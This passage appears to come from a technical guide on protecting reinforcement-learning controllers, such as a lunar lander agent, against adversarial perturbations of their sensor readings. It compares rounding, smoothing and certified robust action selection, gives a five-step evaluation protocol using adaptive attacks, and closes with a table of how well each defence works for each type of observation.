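| Each velocity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 5% | 50% |
| Angle | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 5% | 50% |
| Angular velocity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 10% | 100% |

Four-bit rounding is fine for the positions by this measure, but its bins for angular velocity are almost seven times too wide. The table covers an error in only one reading at a time, so rounding all six at once would require narrower bins.

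The controller hardly needs rounding at a budget of 0.005, although rounding looks workable there. An attacker who pushes every reading in the worst direction moves the steering signal by only 0.011. The attack alone can move that signal by 0.05 only once the budget reaches 0.022. At that budget, the attacker can change at least one rounded reading on about 82% of steps, and each change moves a signal by 0.1, twice the 0.05 limit. Rounding therefore fails for all six readings at any budget large enough to make a defence necessary.

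The argument strictly holds only for a controller that responds in proportion to small errors. A neural network may react sharply to a particular combination of tiny changes that rounding would break up, and a network trained on rounded readings may become less sensitive. The designer should therefore measure the tolerance and test the result.

The six continuous readings need other protection. Training with the regulariser is a sensible start, and a check of each position against the reported velocity would catch sudden jumps. For a DQN lander that can't be retrained, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers another option. Its method assumes that the true state $s$ lies within the attack budget of the received observation $\tilde{s}$ and chooses the action with the best worst-case estimate of future return:

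$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in B(\tilde{s})} Q(s, a)$$

An exact minimum would take too long to compute during flight, so the method uses a fast lower bound. The method adds no delay or rounding error, but its choice is only as good as the network's estimates, and a large assumed budget can make the controller too cautious. The three-step mean is also still a candidate because its delay is short at the lander's control rate, but it should first be tested against an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction.

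### Testing the chosen defence

A designer can test any of these defences in five steps, ideally on several independently trained policies:

1. Measure the clean return with the defence on. If returns vary by 100 points between episodes, 400 episodes give an average with a standard error of five points.
2. Sweep the bin width or window length, both with and without retraining. Continue until the return clearly falls, and convert every window length to seconds.
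3. Add random noise within the attack budget. An attack that does less damage than this noise isn't working.
4. Run an adaptive attack on the whole system. For rounding, use BPDA from several random starting points, add attacks computed on the policy without the squeezer, and try every reachable rounded input where there are few enough. For smoothing, include constant pushes and attacks planned over several steps.
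5. Train attackers by reinforcement learning against the policy with its defence attached, using many different training settings. Report the lowest return that any attack achieves, not an average over attacks.

As a final check, the designer can raise the attack budget until the controller fails. If it never fails, the attack may be faulty or the controller may not be using its readings.

### "Squeeze images, not sensor vectors"

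This rule of thumb fits the rounded lander and the Pong agent, but exceptions are easy to find among both images and sensor vectors. Rounding barely protected photographs from adaptive attacks, and filters helped little when Zhang and colleagues applied them to images of a thin pole. Among sensor vectors, flags are ideal for rounding, and the SAC car lost little return with rounded readings. The Walker2d controller that Luu and colleagues trained with rounding withstood attacks better than plain SAC. Rounding gave skeleton data some protection, but it made fault detection less accurate even though the input was twenty times larger than a skeleton frame.

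Rounding can remove the attack if the gaps between the values that clean readings take are wider than twice the attack budget. Otherwise, it can help only when the task tolerates coarse readings and the policy has trained with them. The table applies this test to each type of observation. "Tested" means that an experiment included an attack, and "inferred" means that the assessment rests on a calculation or on results for other data.

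| Observation | Rounding | Smoothing across neighbours | Smoothing over time | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Tested: strong for nearly black-and-white images, weak for photographs | Tested: helps mainly against static attacks | Unknown | Tested: helps |
| Range arrays | Tested on detectors only: 1 cm bins useless against 10 cm attacks | Tested on labelling only: helps against static attacks | Inferred: delay of about 0.14 s for three scans | Tested on labelling, where it helps, and on object detectors |
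| Skeletons | Tested on recognition only: partial protection | Unknown | Unknown | Tested on recognition only: little protection |
| Industrial windows | Tested on fault detection: mixed protection, lower accuracy | Inferred: unsuitable, because the sensor order is arbitrary | Tested on other time series: small benefit | Tested on fault detection: helps, but can lower accuracy |
| Hourly grid readings | Unknown | Inferred: unsuitable | Inferred: delay of an hour or more | Tested: helps |
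| Short continuous vectors | Tested: harmful on the lander, partial protection after retraining on robots | Inferred: unsuitable | Tested against static attacks only: helps one lander agent, harms a car | Tested: helps, to varying degrees |
| Flags with values 0 and 1 | Inferred: removes any push below 0.5 | Inferred: unsuitable | Inferred: delays the signal | Tested on a grid of flags: helps |
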